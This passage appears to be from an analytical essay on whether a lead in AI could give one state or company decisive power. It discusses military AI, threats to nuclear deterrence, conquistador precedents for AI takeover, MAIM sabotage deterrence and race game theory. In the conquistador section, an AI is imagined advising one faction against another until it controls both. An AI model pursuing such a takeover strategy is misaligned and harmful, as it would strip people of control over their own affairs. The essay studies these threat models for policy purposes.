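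An AI lead might differ on both points. Copying software is much faster than making plutonium, so a leader might not need years to turn a breakthrough into a large force. If AI also offered a way to disarm a rival without killing millions of people, the leader would have less reason to hold back. But if the decisive weapon were a fleet of drones, the leader would still need time to build them.

### Why the first military AI might disappoint

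In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, an essay published by Perry World House at the University of Pennsylvania, political scientist Weisiger (2025) argues that the military advantage of being first would be real but smaller than many people expect. Weisiger considers better decisions and faster decisions separately.

Better decisions help less in war than in most activities because opponents can make themselves unpredictable. Suppose an army can attack from the north or the south, and the defender has enough troops to hold only one side. If the defender chooses at random, even a perfect strategist will pick the undefended side only half the time. Weisiger's historical example is Germany's defeat of France in 1940. It depended on a deception that could have ended with the German army surrounded, and a better mind might have found the best gamble but could not have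 made it safe. (A system that could see where the defender's troops were would escape this problem, so much depends on whether armies can still hide.)

Weisiger thinks AI is most likely to outperform people in cyber warfare. Even there, an AI could not reliably reach critical computers that aren't connected to any network. Weisiger wrote this about a year before Anthropic and OpenAI announced their discoveries in cryptography. Those discoveries make a damaging attack on connected systems easier to imagine, but breaking a code does not by itself give access to a disconnected computer.

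Other obstacles limit the advantage of faster decisions. Drones have become central to the war in Ukraine, and both sides have responded with jamming equipment and nets. Modern armies also have so much firepower that no system survives long near the front, so a country with superb AI would need a constant supply of new machines. Its factories could then limit it more than its software. Weisiger adds that AI well below human level will provide much of the benefit of speed, so a slightly less advanced opponent may already have it.

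Weisiger, like Mateusz, doubts that even a victory would bring political control. Weisiger also expects AI propaganda to help little, because people who suspect that a message comes from an enemy's AI may resist harder.

Weisiger's most important claim is that a country able to hide a few nuclear weapons can threaten losses that no attacker would accept, however good the attacker's AI is.

### Whether AI could defeat nuclear deterrence

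The Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) disputes this claim. Deterrence works only if enough weapons survive a first strike to retaliate, and a large gap in AI might make that doubtful. Pimpale lists several ways an attacker could escape retaliation: destroy all the victim's missiles and submarines, kill the leaders who would order it, shoot down whatever the victim launched, or shelter its own population.

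Destroying every weapon is extremely difficult if each has to fail separately. With a 99% chance of destroying each of 300 warheads, an attacker would have only about a 5% chance of destroying them all. A shared weakness, such as a flaw in the system that transmits launch orders, could make success far more likely. The Washington Times (2025) reports that Jim Mitre of RAND told the US Senate about a possible "wonder weapon" of a similar kind, a cyberattack so effective that the victim could not launch one in return.

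So Weisiger's argument is strong if the leader's AI makes existing weapons somewhat better, but weaker if the AI finds a flaw that nobody else knows about. An attacker would also need great confidence that the flaw was real, since it could not fully test the attack beforehand.

### Conquests by small forces

A leader might not need superior weapons in every area if it could get others to fight for it. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) supports this with three conquests of the early 1500s.

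Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and 13 horses to conquer an empire of several million people. By the final assault on its capital two years later, he had about 1,000 Spanish soldiers and 80,000 to 200,000 local allies, many of whom resented Aztec rule. Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, took the emperor hostage and gave orders through him. Afonso de Albuquerque usually had about 1,000 Portuguese soldiers and by 1513 had taken strategic ports around the Indian Ocean from opponents who sometimes had more cannon.

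Kokotajlo thinks the conquistadors had better technology than their opponents, though not overwhelmingly better, and more experience dealing with unfamiliar peoples. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he describes conquest as a largely diplomatic process in which each victory brings allies for the next battle. By analogy, an AI or the people using it could start with few resources, advise one faction against another, and end up controlling both.

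The obvious objection is that disease helped the conquerors. Smallpox killed enormous numbers of people in Mexico and Peru, and an epidemic had helped start the civil war that Pizarro found among the Incas. Kokotajlo at first limited his conclusion to times of chaos in response, but withdrew that limit after reading more history. His best evidence is Afonso, who succeeded without an epidemic. However, Afonso's conquest was also the least complete, because he set out to hold ports and did not try to conquer whole empires.

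*Myths of military revolution* disputes how much technology mattered. It attributes early European expansion to local allies and especially to Europeans' deference to powerful non-European states. The point about allies agrees with Kokotajlo, but the deference suggests that small forces often got as far as they did by leaving the strongest powers alone, which an AI leader seeking a decisive advantage could not do.

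Famous conquests are also a biased sample. The Asian Review of Books piece on *Empires of the Weak* points to North Africa, where Portugal and the Habsburgs spent huge amounts of money and men for little return. Asked about failures after his talk, Kokotajlo estimated that six to twelve other expeditions had wandered around the Americas, found little and died. He noted that Cortés and Pizarro nearly died too.

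No conqueror has ever taken the whole world. One participant in the discussion observed that large premodern empires rarely grew much beyond 60 million people, and that the Mongol empire, which reached about 110 million, split within a generation. Distance and divided loyalties made them hard to hold together. An AI that could run thousands of identical copies might have less trouble with either, if the copies stayed loyal to the same leader.

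The conquistadors were latecomers, more like grey squirrels than early yeasts. They show that a group with a modest advantage can sometimes defeat a much larger opponent, but not that the first to gain an advantage will keep it. Portugal had an early lead in the Indian Ocean but did not hold its position there permanently. The Omanis took Portuguese Mombasa in 1698 despite its European-style fortifications.

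### What rivals and governments could do first

Unlike the Aztecs, who had almost no warning of the Spanish invasion, governments have had years of warning about advanced AI and may act before a lead becomes decisive.

When a company becomes too dominant, courts can use competition law to block its mergers, make it share its patents or break it up, but they usually work slowly. The US government sued AT&T, the owner of the Bell telephone system, in 1974 and broke it up in 1984. Ten years is far too long if an AI lead becomes decisive within months. A government may also prefer to protect a national champion, and no court can enforce competition law between superpowers. The nearest counterpart in ecology is Wittmann and Fukami's model, in which a species becomes easier to attack as it becomes common, but that check works automatically.

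States can also threaten force. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a system of deterrence based on states' fear that a rival will build superintelligence alone, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Each country would make clear that it was prepared to disrupt such a project, first by covert sabotage, then by open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, by physical attacks on data centres. The main trigger would be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without people.

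Under MAIM the follower would strike the leader, the reverse of what advocates of preventive war wanted in the 1940s. The follower might not need comparable AI to do so. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that large data centres are hard to hide or bury, that security at most AI companies is poor, and that the supply of advanced chips depends on a few vulnerable companies.

Critics doubt that the threat of sabotage would work. A country that would lose only its AI project to sabotage has little reason to give the project up voluntarily, since it would lose the project either way. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still slow a determined rival by making it spend money on protection, and would steer it away from the most alarming kinds of research. Another critic, David Abecassis, worries that a recursion might take only days or weeks, leaving no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja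 answer that most projections give months to years. Like Bostrom's distinction between fast and slow takeoffs, this disagreement matters because a rival can interrupt a process only if it has time to notice it.

Better defences could make the arrangement more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, the only threat left would be a missile strike. A country would then have to choose between accepting its rival's lead and risking a war.

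Deterrence of this kind has no close counterpart in ecology or markets. Nectar bacteria poison yeasts with acid, but not because of what the yeasts might become. Firms do look ahead, and in Fudenberg and colleagues' first model a follower gives up as soon as it sees it is behind. But a state that fears for its survival cannot quit the contest and invest elsewhere, as a firm can.

Countries might instead agree to go more slowly. Firms sometimes agree to limit production, which competition law generally forbids, but species cannot bargain. Whether countries would keep such an agreement depends on how much they think being first is worth. *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose between a normal pace and a faster, riskier one.

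Suppose, for example, that being first is worth 10 points and being second is worth 4. If both countries go at the normal pace, each has an equal chance of being first and expects 7 points. If only one races, it is certain to be first, but the dangers of racing take 2 points from each country, whether one races or both do. Racing alone then brings 8 points, which is better than 7. If the other country races, joining it brings an expected 5 points and holding back brings 2. Both therefore race and expect 5 points each, although each would have expected 7 if neither had raced.

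If the dangers subtract 4 points instead, racing alone brings only 6, and neither country gains by breaking an agreement. But each would still race if it expected the other to, so they need a way to check on each other. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest inspecting data centres and verifying where chips are. They see deterrence as a route to such agreements, because countries rarely accept inspections without a strong reason. In the simplest model in RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, however, the United States and China, left to themselves, sabotage each other even though cooperation would bring the most growth.

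Making second place less frightening could also help. In the example where the dangers subtract 2 points, raising the value of second place from 4 to 8 would let each country expect 9 points if both kept to the normal pace, while racing alone would still bring only 8. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose a similar strategy called AGI Rideout, in which the United States would make its AI industry more resilient and prepare defences against an opponent's AI-enabled weapons. If such defences worked, a country could tolerate coming second and would have less reason to race or to bomb a data centre.
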